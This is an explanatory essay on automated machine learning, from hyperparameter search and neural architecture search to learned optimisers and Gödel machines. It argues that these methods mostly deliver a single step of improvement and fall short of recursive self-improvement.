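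Automated machine learning (AutoML) had software designing machine-learning models well before language models could write usable code. If the threshold is any feedback at all, AutoML is a fair candidate for the start of the singularity. Zhang and colleagues class neural architecture search, the branch of AutoML that searches for a network's structure, as weak self-improvement because it optimises within a fixed framework and its returns diminish. Lambert, who did his doctorate between 2017 and 2022, remembers immense excitement about AutoML at the time but says, "The hype never translated into changing my job." The searches found working networks, but a network that sorts photographs cannot take over the search that found it, however good its design.

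## How automated machine learning finds a model

A person who tunes a model by hand trains it, looks at the score, changes a setting and trains it again. AutoML software automates this cycle with two loops, one inside the other. The outer loop proposes a design, for instance a network of twelve layers with a learning rate of 0.05, and the inner loop trains a model of that design. The software then scores the trained model, and the outer loop uses the score to choose its next proposal. When the time or money runs out, the software returns the design with the best score.

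The score has to come from data that the inner loop did not train on. A model with enough parameters can memorise its training examples, so engineers hold some examples back as a validation set. They usually hold back a second set, the test set, which neither loop uses, because choosing the best of many scores favours lucky ones. Suppose a search tries 1,000 equally good designs, each with a true error rate of 10 percent, and scores each on 1,000 validation examples. If luck affects each score independently, the best one will show an error rate of about 7 percent, and only a test on fresh data would show that it is no better than the rest.

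### Choosing an algorithm and its settings together

In 1976 the computer scientist John Rice described the algorithm selection problem, which is how to choose an algorithm for a given input when several can do the job and none is best on every input. Rice proposed measuring features of the input and finding a rule that maps those features to the algorithm likely to perform best. Choosing a machine-learning algorithm for a dataset is one case of this general problem.

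In machine learning the choice of algorithm is only half of the decision, since a good algorithm with bad hyperparameters can lose to a worse one with good hyperparameters. Thornton, Hutter and colleagues (2012), in *Auto-WEKA*, proposed making both choices at once. They were surprised to find no evidence that anyone had considered the joint problem before, and named it CASH, for "combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization". In symbols, the task is to find

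(A\*, λ\*) = argmin over A ∈ 𝒜 and λ ∈ Λ_A of (1/k) · Σᵢ₌₁ᵏ L(A_λ, Tᵢ, Vᵢ)

Here 𝒜 is the list of available algorithms, Λ_A is the set of hyperparameter settings that algorithm A accepts, and A_λ is algorithm A with the settings λ. The software divides the data into k equal parts. It takes each part in turn as the validation set Vᵢ and trains on the rest, Tᵢ. L is the share of validation examples that the trained model gets wrong, and "argmin" means the choice with the smallest average of the k errors.

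For example, suppose k is 3 and there are two algorithms, a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. The decision tree sorts examples with a series of yes-or-no questions. With at most three questions, it gets 12, 10 and 14 percent of the examples wrong on the three parts, and with at most twenty, it gets 9, 15 and 15 percent wrong. The nearest-neighbour method gives each example the most common answer among the five training examples most like it, and gets 11, 9 and 10 percent wrong. The average error rates are 12, 13 and 10 percent, so the solution is the nearest-neighbour method with five neighbours.

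Different algorithms have different hyperparameters. A decision tree, for example, has no setting for the number of neighbours. Thornton and colleagues handled this by treating the choice of algorithm as another hyperparameter, which determines which of the others apply. This turns combined algorithm selection and hyperparameter optimization (CASH) into a single large hyperparameter search.

### Random search and Bayesian optimisation

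Gradient descent can't solve this problem directly, because there is no slope between a decision tree and a nearest-neighbour method. The simplest alternative is random search, which draws every design at random from the search space, the set of designs it can consider. If 5 percent of the designs are good enough, 60 random draws will include at least one of them about 95 percent of the time (1 − 0.95⁶⁰), however many hyperparameters there are. Random search tends to beat a regular grid when only some of the hyperparameters matter. A three-by-three grid over the learning rate and the number of layers trains nine models but tests only three learning rates, while nine random draws test nine different learning rates.

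Random search does not use the results of earlier trials to choose the next one. Snoek, Larochelle and Adams (2012) point out in *Practical Bayesian Optimization of Machine Learning Algorithms* that when each trial means training a model, extra calculation to choose the next trial well is easy to justify. Bayesian optimisation fits a statistical model to the scores so far and uses it to estimate the error of untried designs and how uncertain each estimate is. The software trains the most promising design, adds its score to the data, refits the statistical model and repeats.

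A common definition of the "most promising" design is the one with the highest expected improvement. This is the average value of max(c_min − c(λ), 0) under the statistical model's predictions, where c_min is the lowest error so far and c(λ) is the unknown error of a new design. If the lowest error so far is 10 percent, a candidate that will almost certainly score 9.5 percent has an expected improvement of about 0.5 points. A second candidate has an even chance of scoring 6 or 16 percent. Its average error is 11 percent, worse than the current best, but its expected improvement is half of 4 points, or 2 points. The software therefore tries the second candidate. A bad result uses only one trial, and the search can still return the old design.

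In 2013, Thornton and colleagues presented Auto-WEKA, which applied this method to WEKA, an open-source collection of machine-learning programs. It could choose among 39 classification algorithms and several ways of selecting which columns of the data to use, with 786 hyperparameters in all. Even with at most ten values for each hyperparameter, that makes more than 10⁴⁷ combinations. The better of its two optimisers, SMAC, tested each design on one part of the data at a time, so it could drop a poor one after a single part. It also chose every second design at random, in case its statistical model was misleading.

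They tested Auto-WEKA on 21 datasets. The results confirmed Rice's point that no algorithm is best on every problem: with default settings, each of WEKA's algorithms did at least 22 percent worse than the best one on some dataset. The main comparison was with a random search over a grid of settings, which took an average of 400 hours of processor time per dataset. Auto-WEKA had 120 hours and reached a lower validation error on 20 of the 21. Its lead was smaller on the test data, where it beat both the random search and the best default algorithm on 15 datasets, tied on three and lost on three. Some of its lead on the validation data had been luck of the kind described above. This is less of a problem with more data, and Auto-WEKA did best on all of the 11 largest datasets.

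One of those large datasets was CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small colour photographs in ten classes, such as cats and trucks. Auto-WEKA's best error rate on it was 62 percent, compared with 90 percent for random guessing. Four years later, convolutional neural networks, which slide small filters across an image to detect patterns wherever they occur, misclassified under 4 percent of the same photographs. WEKA did not include convolutional networks, so Auto-WEKA could not have found one however many of its 10⁴⁷ combinations it tried.

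Auto-sklearn, which Matthias Feurer and colleagues published in 2015, applied the same approach to scikit-learn, a popular library for the programming language Python. It added two steps. Before searching, it found similar earlier datasets and started from settings that had done well on them, which revived Rice's idea of choosing by features. After searching, it combined several of the models it had trained instead of keeping only the best. *Regularized Evolution for Image Classifier Architecture Search* (Real, Aggarwal and colleagues, 2018) lists both techniques among the ways to reduce the computation a search needs.

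### Stopping poor candidates early

Another way to save compute is to stop training bad models before they finish. Jamieson and Talwalkar (2015) applied an algorithm called successive halving to this task in *Non-stochastic Best Arm Identification and Hyperparameter Optimization*. The algorithm gives every candidate the same small amount of training, discards the worse half, and repeats with more training for the survivors until one is left.

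The proportion dropped in each round can be more or less than half. Suppose there are 81 candidates, the software drops two-thirds of them after each round, and a full training run takes 81 units of compute. All 81 candidates train for 1 unit each, the best 27 for 3 units, the best 9 for 9, the best 3 for 27, and the last one for 81. Each round uses 81 units, so the five rounds use 405. Training all 81 candidates fully would use 6,561 units, about sixteen times as much. If the software saves its partly trained models and resumes them instead of starting again, the total falls to 297 units.

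Early cuts can eliminate a design that starts slowly but would have won at the end, such as a network with a low learning rate. Starting with more candidates means less training for each before the first cut, and nobody knows in advance which balance suits a given problem. *Hyperband* (Li, Jamieson and colleagues, 2016) avoids this choice by running several versions of the contest. With the same numbers, it runs five: one starts 81 candidates at 1 unit each, the next 34 at 3 units, then 15 at 9 units, 8 at 27 units, and finally 5 that all get the full 81 units. On the problems tested in the paper, Hyperband was 5 to 30 times faster than popular Bayesian methods.

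Hyperband still draws its candidates at random. *DEHB* (2021), which combines Hyperband with an evolutionary search, notes that Hyperband can fall behind Bayesian optimisation in longer runs because it doesn't learn from the designs it has already sampled. Bayesian optimisation can be used together with early stopping, since it selects which design to try next, while early stopping determines how long to try it.

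### Searching for the structure of a neural network

Neural architecture search (NAS) builds new network structures from smaller parts, whereas Auto-WEKA chose among algorithms that people had already written. *Neural Architecture Search* (Elsken, Metzen and Hutter, 2018) divides any NAS method into a search space, a search strategy and a performance estimation strategy. The search space defines which parts are available and how they may connect. The search strategy determines which network to try next. The performance estimation strategy predicts how well a network would perform, most simply by training and testing it. Training large networks takes so much computation that it limits how many the search can try.

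The work that made the field famous came from Google. Zoph and Le (2016), in *Neural Architecture Search with Reinforcement Learning*, started from the observation that a string of symbols can describe a network's structure, so a network that produces strings can design networks. Their "controller" was a small recurrent network, a type that handles sequences one item at a time and carries information forward from item to item. For CIFAR-10 the procedure went as follows:

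1. The controller describes a convolutional network layer by layer. For each layer, it picks the height and width of the filters (1, 3, 5 or 7 pixels), how many filters to use (24, 36, 48 or 64), and which earlier layers to take input from. It draws each choice at random according to probabilities that depend on its previous choices.
2. The software builds this "child network" and trains it on 45,000 photographs for 50 epochs, or passes through the data.
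3. It measures the child's accuracy on 5,000 other photographs. The controller's reward is the best accuracy of the last five epochs, cubed. Cubing stretches the differences at the top: going from 90 to 95 percent accuracy raises the reward from 0.73 to 0.86.
4. The software adjusts the controller's parameters so that choices which led to a high reward become more likely.
5. The cycle repeats, with two more layers allowed after every 1,600 networks.

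The fourth step uses a rule called REINFORCE, because the software has no formula for how the accuracy of a trained network depends on the controller's parameters θ. For a design made of the choices a₁ to a_T, the rule changes θ in the direction

Σₜ ∇_θ log P(aₜ | earlier choices; θ) · (R − b)

R is the reward and b is a running average of recent rewards. The gradient term points in the direction that makes choice aₜ more probable. If b is 0.75 and a network's reward is 0.80, R − b is positive, and every choice that went into the network becomes a little more likely. If the reward is 0.68, every one of those choices becomes less likely. The rule doesn't identify which choices raised or lowered the reward, so a single network provides very little information, and the controller needs thousands of them to improve.

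At any moment, 800 child networks were training on 800 GPUs, the chips that do most neural-network training. After the search had trained 12,800 networks, Zoph and Le took the one with the best validation accuracy, tuned its learning rate and a few other settings with a small grid search, and trained it fully. The first search found a 15-layer network with a test error of 5.50 percent. A wider search space led to a 39-layer network with an error of 4.47 percent, which fell to 3.65 percent when Zoph and Le added 40 filters to each layer. The best comparable human-designed network, a DenseNet, had an error of 3.74 percent. Another DenseNet reached 3.46 percent, but the comparison is inexact because it used 1×1 filters to reduce its number of parameters and Zoph and Le's networks did not. With some human help at the end, the controller had roughly matched the best human designers on this dataset.

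In a second experiment, the controller designed a recurrent cell, the unit that a recurrent network applies at every step of a sequence. The search space held about 6 × 10¹⁶ cells, and the search could try about 15,000 of them. Zoph and Le tested the results on Penn Treebank, a standard body of English text, using perplexity, roughly the number of equally likely words a model is choosing between when it predicts the next one. Their best cell achieved 62.4, compared with 66.0 for the best earlier model. It also slightly improved Google's translation system when it replaced the usual cell, the LSTM, without retuning.

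This experiment came closer to a closed loop than the one with photographs did, because the controller was a recurrent network made of LSTM cells and the search had found a cell that outperformed the LSTM. Zoph and Le could have rebuilt the controller with the new cell and searched again, but they report no such experiment, and later searches at Google still used LSTM controllers. The gain would probably have been small, because nearly all of the compute went into training the child networks rather than running the controller.

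### Cheaper searches, from NASNet to DARTS

Zoph and Le do not state how long their search took. *Learning Transferable Architectures for Scalable Image Recognition* (2017), a follow-up paper from Google by Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues, gives 28 days on the 800 GPUs, or 22,400 GPU-days. *Neural Architecture Search* (2023), a survey of a thousand papers on the subject, gives two weeks. Either way, few university groups would have had enough computing power to repeat it, and over the next two years researchers tried different ways to reduce the computation needed.

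The follow-up paper changed the search space. The researchers had noticed that good networks designed by people tend to repeat the same motif, so they fixed the overall layout by hand and had the controller design only two small "cells". One cell keeps the image at the same size and the other halves it, and the final network stacks many copies of each. The search used only small networks trained on CIFAR-10. The researchers then built a much bigger network, NASNet, from the same cells and trained it on ImageNet, which has more than a million photographs in a thousand classes. NASNet classified 82.7 percent of the images correctly, 1.2 percentage points better than the best published human design, with 28 percent less computation.

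Real and colleagues kept NASNet's search space but replaced the controller with evolution. Their program starts with 100 random designs. In each cycle, it draws 25 of them at random, copies the most accurate, makes one small random change to the copy, trains it, and adds it to the population. It then removes the oldest design rather than the worst. Training is noisy, so a mediocre design sometimes scores well by luck. If the program removed only the worst designs, a lucky one could stay for the whole search and fill the population with its descendants. Because the program eventually removes every design, a structure lasts only if its copies keep scoring well each time they are retrained. A 469-million-parameter version of the resulting design, AmoebaNet-A, reached 83.9 percent accuracy on ImageNet.

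Neither paper did much to reduce the computing time spent on performance estimation. A search would train a network for hours, record a single score and throw the trained weights away. *Efficient Neural Architecture Search via Parameter Sharing* (Pham, Guan and colleagues, 2018) introduced ENAS, a system that reuses the weights. Every candidate is part of one large network, and candidates that include the same operation share its weights. The software alternates between training these shared weights and training the controller, so it can score a new candidate almost immediately. The scores are rougher because the weights have to suit many different networks, but the search ran on one GPU in less than a day.

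Liu, Simonyan and Yang (2018), in *DARTS*, removed the controller. In other systems, each connection in a cell carries one operation, such as a small filter or a large one. In DARTS it carries a weighted mixture of all the possible operations, and the mixing weights, α, can change smoothly. Gradient descent can therefore adjust the structure as well as the network's ordinary weights w. The problem is to

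minimise L_val(w\*(α), α) over α, where w\*(α) = argmin over w of L_train(w, α)

This is the nested search in continuous form. The inner line trains the weights w on training data, and the outer line adjusts the structure α to reduce error on validation data. Solving the inner problem completely for every small change in α would take far too long, so DARTS takes a single training step on w before each adjustment to α. At the end, it keeps the strongest operations and discards the rest. For example, if a connection's mixture has become 70 percent small filter, 20 percent large filter and 10 percent averaging, DARTS keeps the small filter.

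Liu and colleagues also tested whether the outer loop needs separate data. When they optimised structure and weights together on all of the data, the best cell had an error of 3.56 percent. Alternating between the two on the same data gave 4.16 percent, worse than picking cells at random. DARTS, which uses separate data for structure and weights, reached 2.76 percent.

| System | Search strategy | CIFAR-10 test error | Hardware and time | GPU-days |
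|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zoph and Le | Reinforcement learning | 3.65% | 800 GPUs; 28 days by the NASNet paper's account | 22,400 |
| NASNet-A | Reinforcement learning | 2.40% | 500 GPUs, 4 days | 2,000 |
| AmoebaNet-A | Evolution | 3.34% | 450 GPUs, about 7 days | 3,150 |
| ENAS | Reinforcement learning with shared weights | 2.89% | 1 GPU, 11.5 hours | 0.5 |
| DARTS | Gradient descent | 2.76% | 1 GPU, four runs of a day each | 4 |

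The errors in the table are not strictly comparable. NASNet's 2.40 percent comes from a network with 27.6 million parameters, about eight times as many as DARTS, and a version of NASNet similar in size to DARTS had an error of 2.65 percent. NASNet, ENAS and DARTS also trained with "cutout", which blanks out random patches of the training images and lowers the error of almost any network. The AmoebaNet figure comes from training without it. When Liu and colleagues retrained the NASNet-A and AmoebaNet-A cells in their own set-up, with cutout, they got 2.83 and 3.12 percent. Differences of a few tenths of a point between these systems may therefore come from how the researchers trained the final network rather than from the search.

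The difference in GPU time is too large for that explanation. Between 2016 and 2018 the GPU time needed for a search fell by a factor of more than 40,000, although ENAS also ran on a faster GPU model. But researchers invented the repeated cell, the shared weights and the continuous mixture, and no architecture search had produced any of them.

### AI that builds AI

According to the 2023 survey, Zoph and Le's paper started the modern revival of the field and drew substantial media attention. In May 2017 Google's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, brought the work to a much larger audience at the company's developer conference. He described AutoML as neural nets that design neural nets, and said he hoped that within three to five years it would let hundreds of thousands of developers do what only a few people with doctorates could do then. Later that year, after Google published NASNet's results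 on ImageNet, news outlets ran headlines saying that Google's AI had built an AI better than any made by humans.

Some commentators connected this with the singularity, since "AI that builds AI" sounds like Good's machine that designs better machines. Pichai, however, predicted that more people would be able to design networks. He did not say that each network would design a better one. The headlines also overstated the paper's results. Zoph, Vasudevan and colleagues wrote that NASNet beat the best published human design, and that an unpublished one had already matched its 82.7 percent accuracy, though with considerably more computation. People had also laid out the network that held the cells and listed the 13 operations the controller could use, all already common in the field.

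### Where AutoML stands in 2025 and 2026

The three to five years ended between 2020 and 2022, and by then AutoML had become an ordinary product. *Designing for Ethical AI* (2026), a study of AutoML in human resources, cites a 2020 Forrester survey in which 61 percent of data and analytics decision-makers at companies using AI said they had adopted AutoML. The term has also become vaguer. The study's list of AutoML tools includes programs that search for hyperparameters, but also software that labels data, monitors finished models or helps people write code.

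The tools are good at the narrower task of fitting a model to a prepared dataset. *Evaluation of Large Language Model-Driven AutoML in Data and Model Management* (2025) reports that AutoGluon, an open-source package, performs at close to expert level on standard benchmarks, and that commercial platforms from Microsoft, Google and H2O have made models easier to deploy. But it finds that users still need a basic understanding of machine learning to benefit much from the tools. Pichai's hope has therefore come true mainly for people who already knew something about the subject.

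These methods are still taught and used in research. *Deep Learning for Solving and Estimating Dynamic Models in Economics and Finance* (2026) teaches economists to use Bayesian optimisation, successive halving and Hyperband, with the same 81 candidates as in the example above. *Dynamic Design of Machine Learning Pipelines via Metalearning* (2025) cites Auto-sklearn 2.0, which Feurer and colleagues released in 2022, and like it uses experience from earlier datasets to guide a search on a new one.

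The biggest change is in the source of the proposals, which can now be a language model. *Validation-Gated ML Pipeline Synthesis with Expert-Grounded Self-Evolving Skills* (November 2026) cites auto-sklearn alongside systems such as AutoML-Agent, in which several language-model agents divide up the work of building a machine-learning pipeline, from the data to the finished model. A controller like Zoph and Le's starts with no information about networks and has to train thousands of them to find out what works. A language model has already been trained on much of what people have written about the subject, and it can write code for designs that aren't on a predefined list.

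## What automated machine learning leaves to people

The network that an architecture search produces can't run the next search, so a second round has to start with the same software as the first. It will probably find something about as good as before unless people change the inputs. People choose the search space, the evaluator and the data, and they write the rule by which the software learns from the evaluator's scores.

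### A single step of improvement

Bingham (2023) wrote in *Optimizing Neural Networks through Activation Function Discovery and Automatic Weight Initialization* that AutoML methods "execute a single step of improvement" and are not capable of recursive self-improvement. Part of the reason, according to Bingham, is that the optimiser is typically separate from the system it optimises. It can improve that system only so far before performance levels off.

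*Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement in the Era of Large Models* (2026) puts the same point in symbols. A model h does the task. An inductive bias B, which includes the model's architecture, shapes how h learns. An update function U revises B. In AutoML, U is a search rule written by people, and it revises B many times without changing itself. Recursive improvement would revise U as well. Zoph and Le's controller learned during its search, but only from the scores of the networks it designed, and the rule that turned those scores into adjustments never changed.

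Even if programs tuned the search itself, people would still have to write the program at the top. A second program could tune the controller's hyperparameters, and a third could tune the second, but each trial would require a complete search at the level below. Trying 100 settings for Zoph and Le's controller would have taken 100 searches, or 2.24 million GPU-days.

The argument explains why AutoML doesn't use its own results to improve itself, but not how soon the gains level off. That depends on how much better the best designs in the search space are than the ones people would have picked.

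### Random search as a baseline

Li and Talwalkar (2019), in *Random Search and Reproducibility for Neural Architecture Search*, measured this by choosing networks at random from the search space that DARTS used. They gave random search the same kinds of shortcuts that other systems had. One version stopped poor candidates early, keeping the best quarter after each round. Another shared weights between candidates, as ENAS does.

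On the Penn Treebank text, random search with early stopping tried more than 300 recurrent cells in two GPU-days and reached a perplexity of 56.4 (lower is better), compared with the reported 56.3 for ENAS and 55.7 for DARTS. Random search with shared weights reached 55.5, better than any earlier architecture search, but a repeat with different random seeds reached 56.5. On CIFAR-10, random search with early stopping had an error of 2.85 percent, between DARTS at 2.76 and ENAS at 2.89. Random search had looked much worse in earlier papers because they tested so few random designs. The ENAS paper tested one, and the DARTS paper tested 8 on text and 24 on photographs.

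A human-designed LSTM with a more elaborate output layer had already reached 54.4 on the text, better than all of the searched cells, though they would probably have improved with that output layer too. Li and Talwalkar also checked 12 architecture-search papers from leading conferences and found that none supplied everything needed to reproduce its results exactly.

Yang, Esperança and Carlucci (2019), in *NAS evaluation is frustratingly hard*, extended the comparison to eight search methods and five image datasets. For each method and dataset, they drew eight networks at random from the method's own search space, ran the method itself eight times, and trained all sixteen networks the same way. They then calculated the relative improvement,

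RI = 100 × (Acc_m − Acc_r) / Acc_r

where Acc_m is the average accuracy of the networks the method found and Acc_r is the average accuracy of the random ones. On CIFAR-10 the eight methods scored between −0.48 and 0.74 percent, with ENAS at 0.01. In 13 of the 40 combinations of method and dataset, the search did worse than picking networks blindly.

To find out why, they trained 214 random networks from the DARTS space. The worst classified 96.18 percent of the CIFAR-10 test photographs correctly and the best 97.56 percent, so searching for a better network could add little accuracy. Replacing the available operations with deliberately cruder ones changed accuracy by only 0.18 points. Retraining a network with a different random seed changed its accuracy by 0.13 points on average, enough to change the networks' rankings.

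How people trained the networks made far more difference than the search method. Longer training, wider networks and other tricks together added more than 3 points, while the best search method added 0.69. Part of the 3 points is due to AutoML, because one of the tricks, AutoAugment, is a recipe for distorting training images that came from an automated search. Still, people had done most of the design work on these networks before the architecture search began, by choosing the parts and the layout.

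Later benchmarks greatly reduced the computation needed for such comparisons. *NAS-Bench-Suite* (2022) lets researchers simulate a search on an ordinary processor by looking up or predicting the scores of candidate networks. This helps them judge search strategies, but only within search spaces that people have already defined.

### The Transformer

People designed the most important architecture of the period. In 2017, a year after Zoph and Le's paper, a team of eight, most of them at Google, published the Transformer, which now underlies nearly all large language models. It replaces the recurrent cell with attention, an operation that lets each token gather information directly from distant parts of the text. For text, Zoph and Le's controller could choose only among recurrent cells, so it could not have found the Transformer.

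Automated searches improved the Transformer after people had invented it. In *The Evolved Transformer* (2019), David So and two colleagues at Google started an evolutionary search from the human design and matched the quality of the original "big" Transformer with 37.6 percent fewer parameters. In 2021 a larger team led by So published *Primer*. The two small changes that produced most of its gains were squaring the output of a common function inside the network and adding a small convolution to the attention step. With 1.9 billion parameters, Primer needed about a third of the Transformer's training compute to perform equally well on a set of language tasks. This large saving came from adjusting a design that people had supplied, and Primer did not then run the next search.

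Bingham's searches show how small the gains can be when the starting point is already good. They covered a space of 425,896 candidate activation functions, the simple functions that a network's units apply to their inputs. On MobileViTv2, a small image network that combines convolutions with Transformer layers, the best candidate reached 63.96 percent accuracy on ImageNet, compared with 61.39 for the standard ReLU function and 63.83 for a newer one called Swish. The 0.13-point lead over Swish comes from a single training run. Swish was also partly a product of AutoML, since Google researchers had found it by automated search in 2017, though others had already proposed its basic form by hand.

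### Evolving algorithms from basic mathematics

People's choice of parts can limit a search. *AutoML-Zero* (Real, Liang and colleagues, 2020) tried to reduce this limit by giving an evolutionary search no machine-learning concepts, only 65 operations chosen because students typically learn them by the end of high school. Each candidate is a short program with three functions, which all start empty. Setup prepares the memory, Predict turns an input into an answer, and Learn adjusts the memory after seeing the correct answer. The programs then evolve in the same way as the networks in the AmoebaNet search, through random changes such as inserting an instruction.

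Good programs are extremely rare in this space. Even on linear regression, which fits a straight-line relationship to data, only one random program in ten million did as well as a hand-designed reference, and that was after the researchers had narrowed the space to help. Evolution was five times as efficient as random search on that problem. On harder, nonlinear problems, random search found nothing. In the DARTS space, by contrast, nearly every random network is good. This suggests that the less human design goes into a space, the more computation it takes to find anything useful there.

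In one experiment, a "teacher" neural network produced the data, and the evolutionary search could use only the operations that such a network needs. With a single task to solve, the search copied the teacher's weights into the program. With 100 tasks, it had to find a program that could learn, and it rediscovered backpropagation, the standard way to calculate a neural network's gradients. When the search had the wider list of operations and the task was to tell apart pairs of CIFAR-10 classes, the evolved programs beat a hand-designed two-layer network in 13 of 20 runs. The best program reached 84.06 percent accuracy, compared with 82.22 percent for the two-layer network. It used techniques that researchers had taken years to develop, such as normalising gradients and combining the weights from different stages of training.

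These results were far below those of the best human designs. Guessing between two classes gives 50 percent, while the best networks of 2019 got over 98 percent right with all ten classes. The search space lacked the more complex operations needed to express convolution, and its programs handled one example at a time. After the search, the researchers also had to work out what an evolved program's variables did before they could reuse it on new data. For example, a program might use the square of some other quantity as its learning rate because the two happened to coincide on the training tasks. A person had to notice this and substitute a tunable setting.

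The search also did not improve itself. Real and colleagues mention early attempts to find programs that improve themselves and say that they "dropped the self-reflexivity requirement". *Toward Recursive Self-Improvement in Physical AI* (2026) accepts that an algorithm found this way can improve the procedure by which other models learn, but points out that the component producing the revisions doesn't change. A Google team including several of the same researchers later restricted this kind of search to the optimiser, the rule that turns gradients into changes in a network's weights. In 2023 it published Lion, a short rule that people have used to train large models, but Lion did not replace the search that found it.

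### Optimisers that train themselves

Lion is a fixed formula, as is Adam, the optimiser that most researchers used over the past decade. A learned optimiser replaces the formula with a small neural network. Ordinary gradient descent updates a model's weights θ by

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ − α∇L(θₜ)

where L is the error and α the learning rate. A learned optimiser uses

θₜ₊₁ = θₜ + g_λ(∇L(θₜ), …)

where g is the small network, λ is its own set of parameters, and the dots stand for other information, such as past gradients. Researchers look for the λ that gives the lowest error across many training tasks. But λ also needs an optimiser, and that had usually been Adam or another hand-designed rule.

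*Training Learned Optimizers with Randomly Initialized Learned Optimizers* (Metz, Freeman and colleagues, 2021) used the learned optimisers themselves to do this job. The experiment started with ten, all with random parameters, and used members of the group to train one another. About every three hours, the software compared two of them on 100 tasks and kept the better one, along with the optimiser training it. Half the time it then switched to a different trainer from the group. The experiment ran for ten days on 500,000 processor cores.

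At first the optimisers learned slowly or not at all, because random optimisers were training them. After some days they were about as good as Adam with one learning rate for all tasks. Because they were networks themselves, getting better at training networks also sped up their own training. By the end they beat even Adam with a learning rate tuned separately for each task.

This is the clearest closed loop in AutoML. The product takes over part of the design work, and progress speeds up without extra hardware or human effort. In the notation above, part of U changes along with B. People still chose the tasks, the form of the small network and the procedure for selecting the better optimiser. An improved optimiser could find better values for λ but could not add a layer to itself or invent a new kind of input. The tests also used the same range of tasks as the training. Learning curves often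 start slowly and steepen even without feedback, and Metz and colleagues report no parallel run in which Adam trained the optimisers from scratch, so it is hard to tell how much of the acceleration came from the feedback.

The next big project went back to a hand-designed training method. In 2022, Metz and others at Google released VeLO, a general-purpose learned optimiser. They trained it with a standard evolution strategy, using 4,000 months of computing on TPUs, Google's own AI chips. They reported that VeLO needed no hyperparameters and was at least four times as fast as a tuned Adam on half of one set of tasks.

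An independent test was much less favourable. In *Is Scaling Learned Optimizers Worth It?*, Rezk, Antoniou and colleagues (2023) compared VeLO with five hand-designed optimisers at their default settings on four larger training problems. VeLO was neither consistently faster nor consistently better. It also did have an important hyperparameter, because the user must tell it how many steps the training will last. On a problem about advertising clicks, it reached the target only when given a step count 25 percent lower than the time limit allowed, while on one about molecules it needed the full count.

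Moudgil, Knyazev and Belilovsky (2026) report in *Celo2* that VeLO fails on models above 600 million parameters and that learned optimisers have seen little practical use. Their own optimiser needs only 4.5 GPU-hours of training, on images shrunk to 8 by 8 pixels, yet it can train a language model with 1.3 billion parameters about as well as, or better than, a tuned AdamW (the usual version of Adam). They achieved this partly by returning some work to people. The user sets the step size, and the optimiser includes a mathematical operation from Muon, a human-designed optimiser.

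Laboratories also adopted Muon. According to *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), it reaches the same error as AdamW in roughly half the training steps, and the developers of GLM-5 and DeepSeek-V4 both used it for pre-training. Muon was the first serious challenger to AdamW and, like AdamW, was designed by people, even though optimisers had trained themselves five years earlier.

### A machine that rewrites itself after a proof

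In theory, a system could improve every part of itself. *Gödel Machines* (Schmidhuber, 2003) describes a program that may rewrite any of its own code, including the part that decides on rewrites. It starts with an ordinary problem solver, a proof searcher, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the initial program, what is known about the environment, and a utility function, typically the expected total reward over the rest of the machine's life.

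The proof searcher goes through possible rewrites, each paired with a proof about it, looking for a proof that making the rewrite now gives higher expected utility than leaving the program as it is. When it finds one, the machine runs the rewrite, which may replace the proof searcher too.

This test is stricter than asking whether the rewrite helps. Suppose the machine could expect a total reward of 100 if it never changed, and 105 if it made a certain rewrite. If searching a little longer would lead to a different rewrite and a total of 110, the machine can't prove that making the 105 rewrite now is better than waiting. Schmidhuber concludes that any rewrite the machine makes is globally optimal, given its axioms, resources and initial search method. An AutoML program has no such guarantee, since it keeps whichever design has scored best so far.

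The guarantee limits the machine to improvements it can prove. Kurt Gödel showed in 1931 that any consistent formal system rich enough for arithmetic contains true statements that cannot be proved within it, so a Gödel machine will miss some good rewrites even with unlimited computing power. Limited time and memory rule out many more. Schmidhuber replies that if nobody can prove a rewrite useful, "humans cannot do much either".

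The history of machine learning suggests that improvements need not be proved in advance. People learned that the Transformer translated better than recurrent networks by building it and measuring the result. To prove beforehand that a new architecture will sort photographs more accurately, a machine would need sufficiently detailed axioms about photographs, which nobody knows how to write. Yampolskiy groups Gödel machines with brute-force methods that are optimal in theory but not feasible to run.

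In theory, the Gödel machine automates the whole loop of self-improvement, and people supply only the axioms, the utility function and the starting programs. Its successors can also edit the part of themselves that makes improvements, but they don't require proof that a change will help. The best known is the Darwin Gödel Machine of 2025, in which a coding agent changes its own code and then tests whether the change helped.

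### Learning all the parts

In *AI-GAs*, Clune (2019) proposed a research programme to combine these efforts. An AI-generating algorithm would start simple and learn everything needed to produce general AI. It would rest on three "pillars": learning the architectures, learning the learning algorithms, and generating the environments in which the systems learn. Clune thought environments were the least studied and probably the hardest. Researchers might still have to supply some elements, such as the types of artificial neuron.

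Clune contrasted this with the "manual" approach, in which people discover the building blocks of intelligence one at a time and someone later has to fit dozens or hundreds of them together. He argued for automation partly from the history of computer vision, where people first wrote the programs by hand, then hand-designed the features that a learning algorithm would use, and from about 2012 let networks learn everything from the images. Clune expected the same to happen to machine learning itself, and pointed out that an architecture found by automated search held the record on ImageNet. The random-search experiments make that example less convincing, because much of the quality of searched networks came from the search spaces that people had built.

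Clune's other main argument is that the method has already worked once, because evolution produced the human mind. This also bears on the single-step argument, because natural selection stayed much the same while the organisms it shaped became vastly more capable. An optimiser that is separate from its product therefore doesn't have to level off after one modest gain. It seems to have mattered more that evolution had an enormous space of possible organisms, and that organisms kept changing the environment that tested them. AutoML has usually searched a small space and used a fixed test. But evolution needed what Clune calls "unfathomable amounts of computation", and progress at its pace would be far too slow for an intelligence explosion.

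Clune thought, with high uncertainty, that an AI-generating algorithm was more likely than the manual approach to reach general AI first. By 2026 the leading systems had not come purely from either approach. People designed their architectures and optimisers, while training on human writing supplied abilities that the manual approach would have built piece by piece. Laboratories now pay suppliers for environments in which models can practise, which has made the third pillar an industry, but people still do much of the work. Clune later helped create the Darwin Gödel Machine, which starts from an existing language model instead of from scratch.

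### AutoML and the five questions

Applied to AutoML, the five questions about a loop give these answers:

| Question | AutoML in general | Closest exception |
|---|---|---|
| Who does the design work? | Software proposes and tests designs; people choose the goal, space, data and evaluator | AutoML-Zero, where people supply only simple operations and tasks |
| What does the work change? | Hyperparameters or architecture | The learning rule, in AutoML-Zero and learned optimisers |
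| Does the product become the next designer? | No | The optimisers of Metz and colleagues |
| Does the gain survive when compute and labour stay fixed? | A new search is no better at searching than the last | The same optimisers, which sped up on a fixed cluster |
| Do gains persist over rounds? | There is usually one round | Ten days of rounds, with one fixed form of network |

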